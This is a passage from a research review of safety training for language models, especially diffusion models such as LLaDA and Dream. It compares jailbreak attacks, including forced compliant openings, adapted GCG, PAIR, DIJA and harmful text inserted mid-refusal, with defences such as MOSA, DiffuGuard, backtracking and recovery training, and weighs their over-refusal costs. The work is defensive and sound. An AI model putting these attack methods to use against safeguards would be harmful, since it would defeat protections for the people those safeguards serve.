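RAEC helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually not by much on LLaDA. Against the PAIR attack, it lowered LLaDA's rate from 48% to 36%. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. Neither test includes harmless requests that sound alarming, so these figures can't show whether RAEC increases over-refusal.

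The variations the researchers tried don't settle which part of the method matters. With DIJA on JailbreakBench, LLaDA's rate was 5% when RAEC operated for two or four steps, 6% for eight, and 8% for 16 or 64, which is no better than without RAEC. A 64-step window allows everything an eight-step window does, so it is hard to see why a longer window should cancel the benefit. The differences are two or three answers in a hundred and could easily be due to chance.

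*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) reports that DIJA succeeded against LLaDA on JailbreakBench 85.5% of the time, while *Beyond Token Positions* reports 8%. Different judges don't explain the gap, since two people who read the answers for *Beyond Token Positions* found 12% and 14% of them harmful. The two teams probably ran the attack with different settings. RAEC's value as a defence remains uncertain until someone tests it against the stronger version of the attack.

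### Do the middle tokens matter more?

Xie and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about position. They forced phrases into LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions, at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. The later the phrase, the more often the answer was harmful. The model often returned quickly to a refusal after a forced compliant opening, but when the phrase was in the middle, it might begin by refusing and then abandon the refusal to fit the phrase.

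Xie and colleagues changed both the position and the type of phrase in their experiment. They used phrases that agree to help at the first token and phrases that treat the help as already under way in the middle. The middle phrases give more information about the surrounding text, so they may have a stronger effect at any position. *Beyond Token Positions* used the same compliant phrase at every position, which makes it the better test of position alone.

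The change of phrase can't explain everything, though. Xie and colleagues drew from the same set of phrases for all four middle positions and still describe a rise as the position moves later. *Beyond Token Positions* found a steady fall over a similar part of the answer. The two studies also disagree about the start of the answer. Both tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, but one team saw it return to refusing while the other counted 93.93% harmful answers. *DiffuGuard* supports the second result, reporting a rise of 76.9 percentage points after a short compliant opening.

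The results conflict on how harm varies with the position of a forced phrase. The tests differed in answer length, number of steps, phrases and judge, and any of these could contribute to the conflict. Testing both kinds of phrase at every position under the same settings could resolve it. For now, the evidence for the start is stronger, because it comes from two teams and from two models in a test that kept the phrase constant.

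To test how easily an attacker could control the middle of a response, Xie and colleagues adapted the GCG attack to make the model produce a chosen phrase at a chosen position. The attack succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. They attribute the difference to the model's tendency to generate text from left to right, which makes it hard for a prompt to determine the middle of an answer before the model has generated the beginning.

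This led them to a training method called MOSA, for middle-token safety alignment, which teaches the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens. For a sentence s, it computes

R(s) = maxₖ Σⱼ log p(sⱼ at position k + j − 1),

where k runs over the possible starting places in that window. The reward is R for a refusal minus R for a harmful sentence, with the usual KL penalty. Each refusal ends with a token that stops the answer, so even a successful attack on the opening yields only a short harmful text.

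Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions in this way. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same procedure but rewarded refusals in the first tokens. Across eight attacks on AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 73% for the original model, 30% for the copy trained on the first tokens and 7% for the MOSA version. The results for Dream were similar. On mathematics, general knowledge and programming tests, the MOSA version of LLaDA scored between 0.5 and 2.4 points below the original.

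This is good evidence that a refusal in the middle is useful, but it doesn't show that the middle decides the outcome in an ordinary model. The attacks mostly work on the request or the opening of the answer, so a second refusal further in gives the model another chance to stop where the attacks rarely reach. This fits the results of *Beyond Token Positions*, because the opening can have the greatest influence and also be the easiest part to manipulate.

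Xie and colleagues describe answers that start to comply, run into the refusal and then become incoherent, which counts as safe but isn't a proper recovery. They didn't measure over-refusal, although all the training questions were harmful. MOSA covers only one window, unlike A2D, which trains the model to handle harmful content at any position and step. Three of the attacks, redirected at the middle, succeeded against MOSA only 3.8% to 5.1% of the time, but attacks that hid the purpose of the request in a story or metaphor worked better.

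### Changing which predictions the software keeps

Li and colleagues suspected that the rule for committing tokens was part of the problem. Given a jailbreak prompt, LLaDA's deeper layers favoured refusal words at some positions and compliant words at others in the same step. The standard rule commits the predictions with the highest probability, so a compliant word can be committed even if it is only slightly more probable, and it then influences everything generated afterwards.

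As a test, they chose the tokens to keep at random. On the jailbreak prompts of WildJailbreak, LLaDA's harmful rate fell from 23.95% to 20.65%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.7% to 63.9%. DiffuGuard therefore uses randomness mainly at the beginning. At step n of N, it ranks each prediction by

(1 − αₙ) × confidence + αₙ × R, with αₙ = α₀ [1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)],

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. The random part shrinks to zero by the last step. With this change alone, LLaDA's rate on WildJailbreak was 21.0%, and its mathematics accuracy recovered to 71.7%.

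The change hardly affected attacks designed for diffusion models, such as DIJA, which still succeeded 98.1% of the time on AdvBench. Most of the protection against these attacks comes from DiffuGuard's second part, which compares the model's hidden states for the attacked prompt with those for the plain request. If they differ too much, the software blanks out part of the first block and has the model refill it with different tokens. This lowered DIJA's success rate to 51.9%. But the comparison requires the plain request, which a developer may not have when an attacker supplies only the finished prompt.

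Across four models and six tests, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The 14.7% in the abstract comes from combining DiffuGuard with safety instructions added to the prompt. Those instructions alone lower the average to about 33%.

Lee and colleagues later tested DiffuGuard as a baseline for their own defence. The table gives average success rates over three attacks.

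| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffuGuard | Dream | Dream with DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 18.5% | 42.2% |
| HarmBench | 50.4% | 39.4% | 21.3% | 43.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 47.5% | 40.8% | 21.0% | 38.0% |

DiffuGuard helped LLaDA but roughly doubled the attack success rate for Dream. One attack that never succeeded against plain Dream on JailbreakBench succeeded 35.4% of the time with DiffuGuard. A possible reason is that choosing at random gives refusal words a chance when a model's most confident early predictions are compliant, but can only delay refusal words when they are already the most confident predictions. Li and colleagues found a large improvement for Dream in their own tests, so the settings must matter too.

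These mixed results count against DiffuGuard as a general defence, but if anything they support the finding that early steps have the most influence, since changing the early choices had a large effect in both directions. Yusuf and colleagues also apply their safety guidance from the first denoising step and switch it off later, but they do so because earlier work on diffusion found that guidance has to fade over time to avoid degrading the output.

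### Does denoising remove harm?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that denoising tends to correct early mistakes and pull answers towards safety, despite the influence of early tokens. In its experiments, GCG attacks succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on the left-to-right Llama-3-8B. LLaDA's early predictions sometimes contained compliant fragments that a refusal later replaced.

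He and colleagues describe this with a distance to safety,

D(xₜ) = 1 − P(xₜ is safe),

where xₜ is the text with t steps left to go. They assume that every step shrinks the distance by some factor αₜ below 1 (unrelated to the earlier uses of α), so that D(xₜ₋₁) ≤ αₜ D(xₜ). If an attack produces a distance of at most δ with t steps left, the final distance is at most δ × α₁ × … × αₜ. With δ = 0.8 and a factor of 0.95 at every step, for example, it would be at most 0.15 after 32 steps and 0.03 after 64.

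The proposition follows from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether steps actually shrink the distance. He and colleagues estimated D by sampling text at each step and searching it for refusal phrases, and the estimate fell during denoising for most attacks. But neither a row of blanks nor a rough early draft contains a refusal phrase, so the estimate would fall in any run that ends in a refusal, even if the refusal was certain from the first step.

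Young's argument about expected harm applies whatever order a model writes in. A single run can move towards safety or away from it, but the average chance of a harmful final answer can't fall from step to step. The quantity measured here did fall, so it must be something else, most likely the share of drafts in which no refusal phrase had appeared yet.

Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a strong filter. They measured how closely LLaDA's hidden state at each committed token matched a direction associated with harm, and followed the tokens whose match exceeded a normal level. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of these tokens were still above that level after 32 steps and 72% after 96 steps, compared with 64% and 60% in failed ones. A masked model can't change a token after committing it, so later steps can only alter what surrounds it.

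GCG's low success rate is real, but its cause is unclear. For a fair comparison, He and colleagues had LLaDA-1.5 commit its tokens strictly from left to right, so filling in any order can't be the reason. LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B also differ in training data and safety training. He and colleagues found that some disguised requests still succeeded often, including against Gemini Diffusion.

### Order, position or both?

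Position and timing both matter. *Beyond Token Positions* inserted a phrase at different positions but at the same step, and the harmful rate for LLaDA ranged from 94% to 30%. *DiffuGuard* varied the step at which a word was inserted at a fixed position, and early insertion worked much better. The experiments didn't measure the two effects on the same scale, so we can't say which is larger. A single test could compare them by inserting the same phrase either at the start of the response or three quarters of the way in, and either before the first step or halfway through generation.

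In ordinary use the distinction makes less difference, because LLaDA and Dream fill in their answers roughly from left to right. Qi and colleagues' findings on left-to-right models therefore apply quite well here too. Refusals start with stock phrases, and a compliant opening usually leads to a harmful answer. However, in LLaDA and Dream a token far into the text can also affect the words before it. This creates a weakness that left-to-right models don't have, but it also lets a developer place a refusal where it can influence the whole answer.

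DiffusionGemma may offer the best way to test how much generation order affects refusal. According to Google DeepMind, it can still write from left to right with only slightly lower performance. Researchers could give it the same harmful requests and forced openings in both modes. Because the weights and safety training would be identical, any difference in refusals would come from the way it generates text. Comparing LLaDA with Llama can't isolate this effect, because their weights and training also differ.

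## Can a model be trained to recover after a harmful start?

Safety training data rarely includes responses that start harmfully and then recover, so an obvious remedy is to write some and add them. Researchers have also tried penalties, reordered training data and reinforcement learning that starts from harmful text. Most of these methods sharply reduce harmful answers after a short forced opening, but they work less well against openings and attacks unlike those in training.

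### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues collected 256 triples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. To make a recovery example, they kept the first k tokens of h and put the refusal straight after them. Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew k uniformly from 1 to 100. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

0.2 × E[−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(y′ | x′)].

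In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before this training, so the term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The first term is computed only on the refusal's tokens. The harmful tokens serve as context, so the loss does not train the model to write them.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
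| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Most harmful of many samples, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Most harmful of many samples, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers. General helpfulness hardly changed, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

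GCG remained the most successful attack, even though it aims for a compliant opening and a model that can recover from one should resist it well. The text that GCG adds to the request stays in the context for the whole answer, so it may also make recovery harder.

In the training text, a refusal often begins in the middle of a sentence, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't coherent language. The user also still sees the harmful fragment before the refusal.

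### Taking the harmful text back

An early alternative was to delete the harmful start. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token after such a start. The software then discards everything in the response before that token and shows the user only the new answer.

Supervised examples alone barely worked. Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests, and its harmful-response rate was 4.8%, against 5.3% for a model without reset training. DPO on pairs that favoured useful resets over needless ones raised the reset rate to 49.9% and lowered the harmful rate to 1.5%. (The abstract gives the starting rate as 6.1%, which is the final rate for a different model, Gemma-2-2B.)

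Because the models gave so few harmful answers to begin with, many of those resets were probably unnecessary. The resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut throughput by about 12% on the harmful requests. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

A full reset is wasteful when one bad sentence appears after pages of good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore had the model go back to any point and replace only the harmful part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper's training data lowered answer quality, with a model trained on that data winning only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard chat model.

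Sel and colleagues' own method has the model write a command to remove the last X tokens. They insert a harmful passage into one of the model's own safe answers, then train the model to remove the passage and continue the original answer. The text after the deletion is therefore coherent, and the win rate recovered to 49.4%. When testers placed harmful text partway through an answer, the attack success rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 81% to 5% after supervised training and to 3% after reinforcement learning.

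The training reward gives a successful correction the same score, +1, as an answer that was safe throughout, so the model has little reason to avoid harmful text that it can delete afterwards. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read the deleted tokens.

Supervised examples were enough to teach recovery in the study by Qi and colleagues and nearly enough in the one by Sel and colleagues, but not in the one by Zhang and colleagues. The studies used different models and data, so the reason their results differ is uncertain. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues' models had to recover from text they had written themselves, which may not have resembled the harmful text in the training set.

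### A penalty for failing to recover

Young changes the training objective instead of the data, so that positions past the harm horizon, where the harm is already settled, also get a gradient. The added penalty is

μ × E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (1 − P(yₜ is a recovery token | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)) ], summed over every position t.

Recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry" that signal a turn towards refusal. The average covers a chosen set of harmful openings, μ sets the penalty's strength, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken the penalty at later positions.

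Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. If p₀ is the base model's chance of writing a recovery token and p is the trained model's, then

log [p / (1 − p)] = log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β, with β = μγᵗ⁻¹.

At a given position, the penalty adds the same amount to the log-odds of recovery whatever the base chance was. If the base chance is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them to roughly 1.5 to 1, a chance of about 60%.

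The same shift does little for a model that almost never recovers. It raises a base chance of one in a million to only about 0.015%, and reaching 50% would require a shift of 13.8. If the penalty weakens with position, the shift is also smaller at later tokens. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the shift at the 101st token is 1.8, which raises a base chance of 1% to only 6%.

Raising the probability from 1% to 60% produces a KL divergence of about 2.1 at that position, slightly more than Bach and colleagues measured at the first tokens of an ordinary aligned model. In RLHF, however, the KL term averages over the model's own answers, so training the model to recover from a harmful opening it hardly ever writes can add little to that term.

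Training may take a long time to reach this solution, because the penalty's gradient is small when the model rarely recovers. But when p is 1%, the loss on a recovery example, −log p, has a gradient with respect to the log-odds about a hundred times larger than the penalty's, for equal weights. This may help explain why 256 triples were enough.

Young's work is purely theoretical, and the choice of recovery tokens would matter in practice. Young's examples of these tokens include "I", so a model could avoid much of the penalty by writing "I" and then continuing to help.

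### Changing late predictions without recovery examples

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to gradients that weaken along the response, partly because later tokens have longer chains of dependency. They define formulas for the gradient at each position and for the influence of one position on another, but report no values for either. They measured the KL divergence, the number of base-favoured tokens at each position (those more likely under the base model than under the aligned one), and the effects of their own interventions.

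The gradient account also fits poorly with a transformer's shared parameters, since no parameters serve only the early positions.

The method treats base-favoured tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, which doesn't follow from the definition. Each model's token probabilities add up to 1, so if two models assign different probabilities, some tokens will be base-favoured. For example, "Sure" becomes base-favoured when safety training successfully makes it less likely.

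A decoding experiment gives better support for the method. The experiment ran the base and aligned models at every step and lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the token's base and aligned scores. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful answers after a four-token forced opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine general tests changed by no more than 1.2 points.

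This procedure exaggerates differences that training has already produced. After the forced opening, the aligned model must therefore still have given safer text a higher probability than the base model did, even where it went on to comply. This is some evidence that not all later changes are incidental, although the fifth token is early in an answer.

Running two models is expensive, so Bach and colleagues trained the effect into one. They minimised

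KL(student, teacher) + a × Σ z(v)², summed over the 100 most base-favoured tokens v,

where z(v) is the token's raw score and the weight a grows with the share of the vocabulary that is base-favoured. They call the second term the completion loss. The teacher's scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, so the teacher exaggerates the same differences. The squared term pulls scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. It is therefore not purely a penalty on base-favoured tokens.

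The table gives the share of harmful answers after a forced opening and, separately, after fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

| Model | Forced opening: original | Forced opening: new method | Harmless fine-tuning: original | Harmless fine-tuning: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
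| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Bach and colleagues report that their method reduces attacks by 96–98% across model families. In the forced-opening tests, only Llama-2 showed a reduction that large, and Qwen2.5's rate fell by about half. Training on recovery examples worked almost as well on Llama-2, with rates of 0.8% after a forced opening and the same 4.4% after fine-tuning. Their method clearly helps, but its success doesn't confirm the gradient account. Penalising 100 random tokens instead would help test whether the base-favoured ones matter.

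Changing how DPO uses its data can also affect late positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with no recovery examples. The method orders the pairs by whether the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe one, then trains from easy to hard in three stages. At the start of each new stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy in the DPO loss.

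Kumar and colleagues applied this to three models whose original safety training others had removed. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens at positions 20 to 100 in unsafe answers by a mean of 3.3, while the curriculum lowered it by 9.0. In natural logarithms, this makes a typical token about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

Even standard DPO thus changed late predictions considerably, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they stay close to the base model's. But making one harmful text unlikely doesn't ensure recovery, because the model can continue with different harmful words. After a forced opening, the harmful-response rate fell from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. These gains are much smaller than the change in log-probabilities might suggest.

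The order of the data explains only part of the result, because each new frozen copy also lets the model move further from where it began. On Qwen3-8B, updating the copy but shuffling the pairs within each stage gave 43.0%, and gradually adding harder pairs with a fixed copy gave 44.6%. Updating the copy while gradually adding harder pairs brought the figure down to 23.5%.

### Practising recovery with reinforcement learning

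Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover without a prescribed refusal, as long as training begins from harmful text. *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this with a method called Causal GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues started each group from a compliant phrase, a partly written harmful answer or a request with attack text added. Some but not all of the sampled continuations recovered.

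To score them, they first trained a probe to recognise the harmful intent of a request in the model's hidden states despite changes in wording. At each new token, the penalty is

max(0, s − τ),

where s is the similarity between the probe's output at that token and its output for the original request, and τ is a threshold. The penalties add up over the answer. With τ = 0.2 and a similarity of 0.7, each token costs 0.5, so 50 harmful tokens cost 25. Turning back after ten costs only 5, provided that the similarity then drops below 0.2. A general reward model also scores the text, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid the penalty by writing nothing.

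This reward gives credit for stopping early, which a single judgment of the whole answer may not do. Its rationale is less convincing, because Zhou and colleagues want the model to keep representing the request as harmful whether it has written "Sure" or "I cannot", but their reward requires that signal to fade once the model refuses.

They also claim that the signal decays after a compliant opening. The accuracy of a probe trained at the end of the request fell from over 98% to near chance once Llama-2's answer contained a compliant phrase. But the information may have only changed form, since the probe was trained at a different position. *Any-Depth Alignment* trained its probes at positions partway through answers and found a strong signal there.

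Training nevertheless made both attacks less successful. On AdvBench, forced openings succeeded 11% to 51% of the time against the four models before training and never afterward. The success rate of Code Chameleon, an attack that disguises requests by encoding them, fell from between 75% and 96% to about 25%.

Reasoning models need to recover within their thinking as well as in their answers. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained for this with a method called RECAP. For half of the safety prompts, they began the model's thinking with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning led towards compliance when the request was harmful and towards an unnecessary refusal when it was harmless. The reward depended on the final answer, and the inserted words received no gradient.

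When unsafe reasoning was inserted, a Llama model that imitates DeepSeek's R1 gave safe answers 45.1% of the time before training, 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.7% after RECAP. The benefit extended to prompts without inserted reasoning. On WildJailbreak, RECAP reached 88.8%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The flaws in the inserted reasoning mattered. Inserting safe reasoning gave worse results than inserting nothing, probably because the model could earn the reward by following the text it was given. Adding more flawed reasoning didn't always help. Safety declined when every harmful request had an unsafe start, because the model got no practice at beginning safely, and when the inserted text grew from 500 to 700 words.

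In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should practise recovering from its own mistakes, since another model's mistakes may be different. During training, a separate safety classifier checks the model's thinking token by token. When it finds an unsafe passage, the software cuts the thinking at the first unsafe token and saves the beginning. Later training runs start from these beginnings, and newer beginnings gradually replace the oldest.

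Cutting early also makes recovery easier to learn. The method uses a group of answers only if some succeed and others fail. If a model recovers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both outcomes. If it recovers 30% of the time, 94% of them do.

The table shows the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak in the *Self-ReSET* experiments. The first two models imitate R1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
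|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

In these results, RECAP did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. Peng and colleagues found a clear gain on the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 80.7% to 90.7%. The two studies used different models and training data and were run by different teams, so it remains uncertain whether stronger models benefit from training with another model's flawed reasoning. Practising on their own errors helped all three models in the table, though the Llama model gained only slightly more from this than from RECAP.

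### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model that learns to break off whenever something looks harmful may also break off harmless answers. RECAP addresses this by training the model to recover from needless refusals as well as harmful starts. For the Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of helpful answers on XSTest from 90.4% to 78.0%, while RECAP raised it to 91.9%. When Peng and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning only for harmful requests, the model became less helpful the more often they inserted it.

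Evidence on over-refusal from other methods is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report almost none on XSTest after curriculum training, and Self-ReSET lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance only from 98.8% to 96.4%. In the main results for Causal GRPO, scores on mathematics, programming and truthfulness fell by at most 1.6 points, but those results don't cover harmless requests that sound alarming. Qi and colleagues' win rate doesn't cover such requests either, because it comes from general instructions.

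Recovery training can also damage unrelated abilities. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to recover, it lost most of its accuracy in school mathematics. Llama-2's win rate fell only slightly in Qi and colleagues' experiment, so such damage isn't inevitable, but a general win rate could miss a loss confined to mathematics.

### Later fine-tuning and unfamiliar attacks

Fine-tuning can still undo the safety training of a model that has learned to recover. Qi and colleagues' model lost less safety than the original model when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still made it unsafe. Bach and colleagues used their method to repair models that harmless fine-tuning had made less safe. The rate of harmful answers fell to 1% or less on ordinary requests, but only from 78.4% to 44.5% when the response was forced to begin harmfully.

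Zhou and colleagues report much greater durability. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, their Llama-2 model gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model. This is surprising because nothing in their reward limits what later fine-tuning can change.

Many of the best results come from tests that closely resemble the training. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested on openings of up to 40. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused only about half of the requests after 500-token openings. Causal GRPO trains on compliant phrases, partial harmful answers and attack text, and its tests include forced openings and GCG. Its result for Code Chameleon is therefore better evidence of general robustness than its 0% for forced openings.

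Peng and colleagues tested RECAP on several attacks that weren't used in training. The Llama model answered 27.9% of ReNeLLM's disguised requests safely before training, 61.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 84.0% after RECAP. Recovery training can therefore help even when no one has forced the opening of the response.

Training a model to recover helps much less when the reasoning itself hides the harm. *Self-ReSET* tests this by inserting reasoning that makes a harmful request seem progressively less serious. Before training, neither of the R1-style models gave any safe answers. Afterwards, the Qwen model gave safe answers 23.5% of the time and the Llama model 37%, compared with 2% and 10.5% respectively for RECAP.

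## What would position-independent safety training look like?

Recovery examples teach a model to switch to a refusal when its answer begins harmfully. Harmful text can also appear after the model has started to refuse, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* suggests that deeper training alone doesn't cover this case. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. They report that Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time, and that a ten-token passage was often enough to cause this.

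They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways, using the 256 triples of request, refusal and harmful answer from Qi and colleagues. The first version learned ordinary refusals. The second learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening (recovery training). The third learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful passage inside a refusal. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful continuation, for harmful passages of four lengths.

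| Further training | Place of the harmful passage | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery | Inside a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Insertion | Inside a refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary refusals | Opening | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Recovery | Opening | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
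| Insertion | Opening | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

Recovery training only partly carried over to harmful text inside a refusal. Insertion training did far better there, but it was no better overall on harmful openings, where results varied by model. On Gemma-2-9B it was worse than recovery training at every opening length (29.2% against 22.6% after 100 tokens, where lower is better), but on Llama-3.1-8B it was better with long openings (23.1% against 29.0%).

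The absolute rates are probably too high. Lyu and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase and counted every continuation without one as harmful. A continuation that resumed the interrupted refusal mid-sentence could therefore count as harmful. The comparison between recovery and insertion training is more reliable, because both taught the model to restart with the same stock phrases.

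### Training on the worst of 32 positions

Insertion training doesn't use a random position each time. For each triple, it draws 32 positions in the refusal, places the harmful passage at each, and trains on the one where the current model seems most likely to continue harmfully. If τ is the request together with the text up to the end of the passage, the score for choosing is

Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ).

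H is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for a refusal opening, taking whichever of four stock openings the model finds most likely. If τ* is the candidate with the highest score and r the full refusal, training minimises

0.5 × E[−log p(r | τ*)] + 0.5 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)],

where the second term again preserves ordinary answers y′ to harmless instructions x′.

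Suppose that at one position H is −0.5 and R is −3, and at another H is −1 and R is −1.5. The scores are 2.5 and 0.5, so the model trains on the first. As it learns to refuse there, that position's score falls, and another position may then score highest. This is a form of adversarial training, which alternates between finding the hardest case and training on it. Usually both steps use the same loss, but here the search uses Φ and the training uses the refusal loss, so the chosen position may not have the highest loss.

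We can't tell how much the search contributes, because Lyu and colleagues didn't test a version that trains on one random position. Moving the harmful passage into the refusal might account for most of the gain. Insertion training also cut the success rate of GCG from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%, but the comparison was with the original model, not one trained to recover. Lyu and colleagues report no scores for helpfulness or over-refusal, which matter because a model that refused everything would also do well in all these tests.

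### A requirement for any set of fixed tokens

A harmful opening and a harmful passage inside a refusal are two cases of one situation. Some of the text is already in place, part of it is harmful, and the model has to fill in the rest. Let S be the set of positions whose tokens are in place, and let x_S be those tokens. A general requirement for safety training could then be that, for every S and every harmful x_S,

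P(the completion adds further harm | request, x_S) ≤ δ,

where δ is some small number. The model can meet it by stopping, refusing or turning to something harmless.

The requirement concerns only the harm the model adds, because the existing text may already be harmful, and a score for the whole text might then not improve if the model stopped. The model should also complete text as well as before when doing so would add no harm. Without this second condition, a model that always stopped would pass.

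The settings covered so far differ in which sets S can occur.

| Setting | Positions in place | Positions to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | None at the start | All, from left to right |
| Forced opening | The first k | Everything after them |
| Infilling | A beginning and an end | One gap |
| Masked diffusion | Any set, growing at each step | All the others |

When a harmful passage appears inside a refusal, the positions already filled again form an opening and only their content differs, so this case doesn't need a separate row. Safety training therefore has to cover different content as well as different sets of positions.

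An infilling model is given the ending before it writes, but *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) argues that next-token training alone doesn't teach it to plan ahead for that ending. If so, a model might also be slow to detect that the lines it is writing will complete something harmful.

The number of possible sets of filled positions grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of 128 tokens has 128 openings that leave something to write (counting the empty one), 8,256 possible gaps, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible sets of filled positions. Training can only sample from these and has to rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

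### Ending the text at every blank

*A2D* comes closest to the general requirement. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues first measured the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of LLaDA as harmful answers were filled in using three orders: left to right, by confidence and at random. In all three, the divergence started high and fell quickly. Because a random order can place the earliest tokens anywhere in the text, this decline depends on when tokens are generated rather than where they appear. Some of it may be unrelated to safety, because both models become more certain as more of the answer is filled in.

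Their training method changes one thing in ordinary masked diffusion training. The software draws a masking level λ between almost 0 and 1 and turns each token of an answer y into a blank with probability λ, which gives a partly blank text z. The model then minimises

−E[ (1/λ) Σ log q(y*ᵢ | x, z) ], summed over every blank i.

The target y*ᵢ at each blank is the original token if the answer is safe and the end-of-text token if it is harmful. The factor 1/λ makes up for the smaller number of blanks at low masking levels. When λ is high, only scattered pieces of the harmful answer remain, as happens early in generation, while a low λ leaves nearly all of it.

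The examples come from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. The paper's main text reports 30,000 examples, but its appendix reports 3,021, with 1,733 harmful answers and 1,288 safe ones. Some of the safe answers respond to harmful requests, which should teach the model to consider the answer as well as the request.

The table shows attack success rates on 160 HarmBench requests for the original models and two trained versions. One version learned to write ordinary refusals to harmful BeaverTails requests, and the other was trained with A2D.

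| Model | Fixed attack prompts | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Forced opening | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA, refusals | 5.0% | 65.4% | 41.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Dream | 0.2% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
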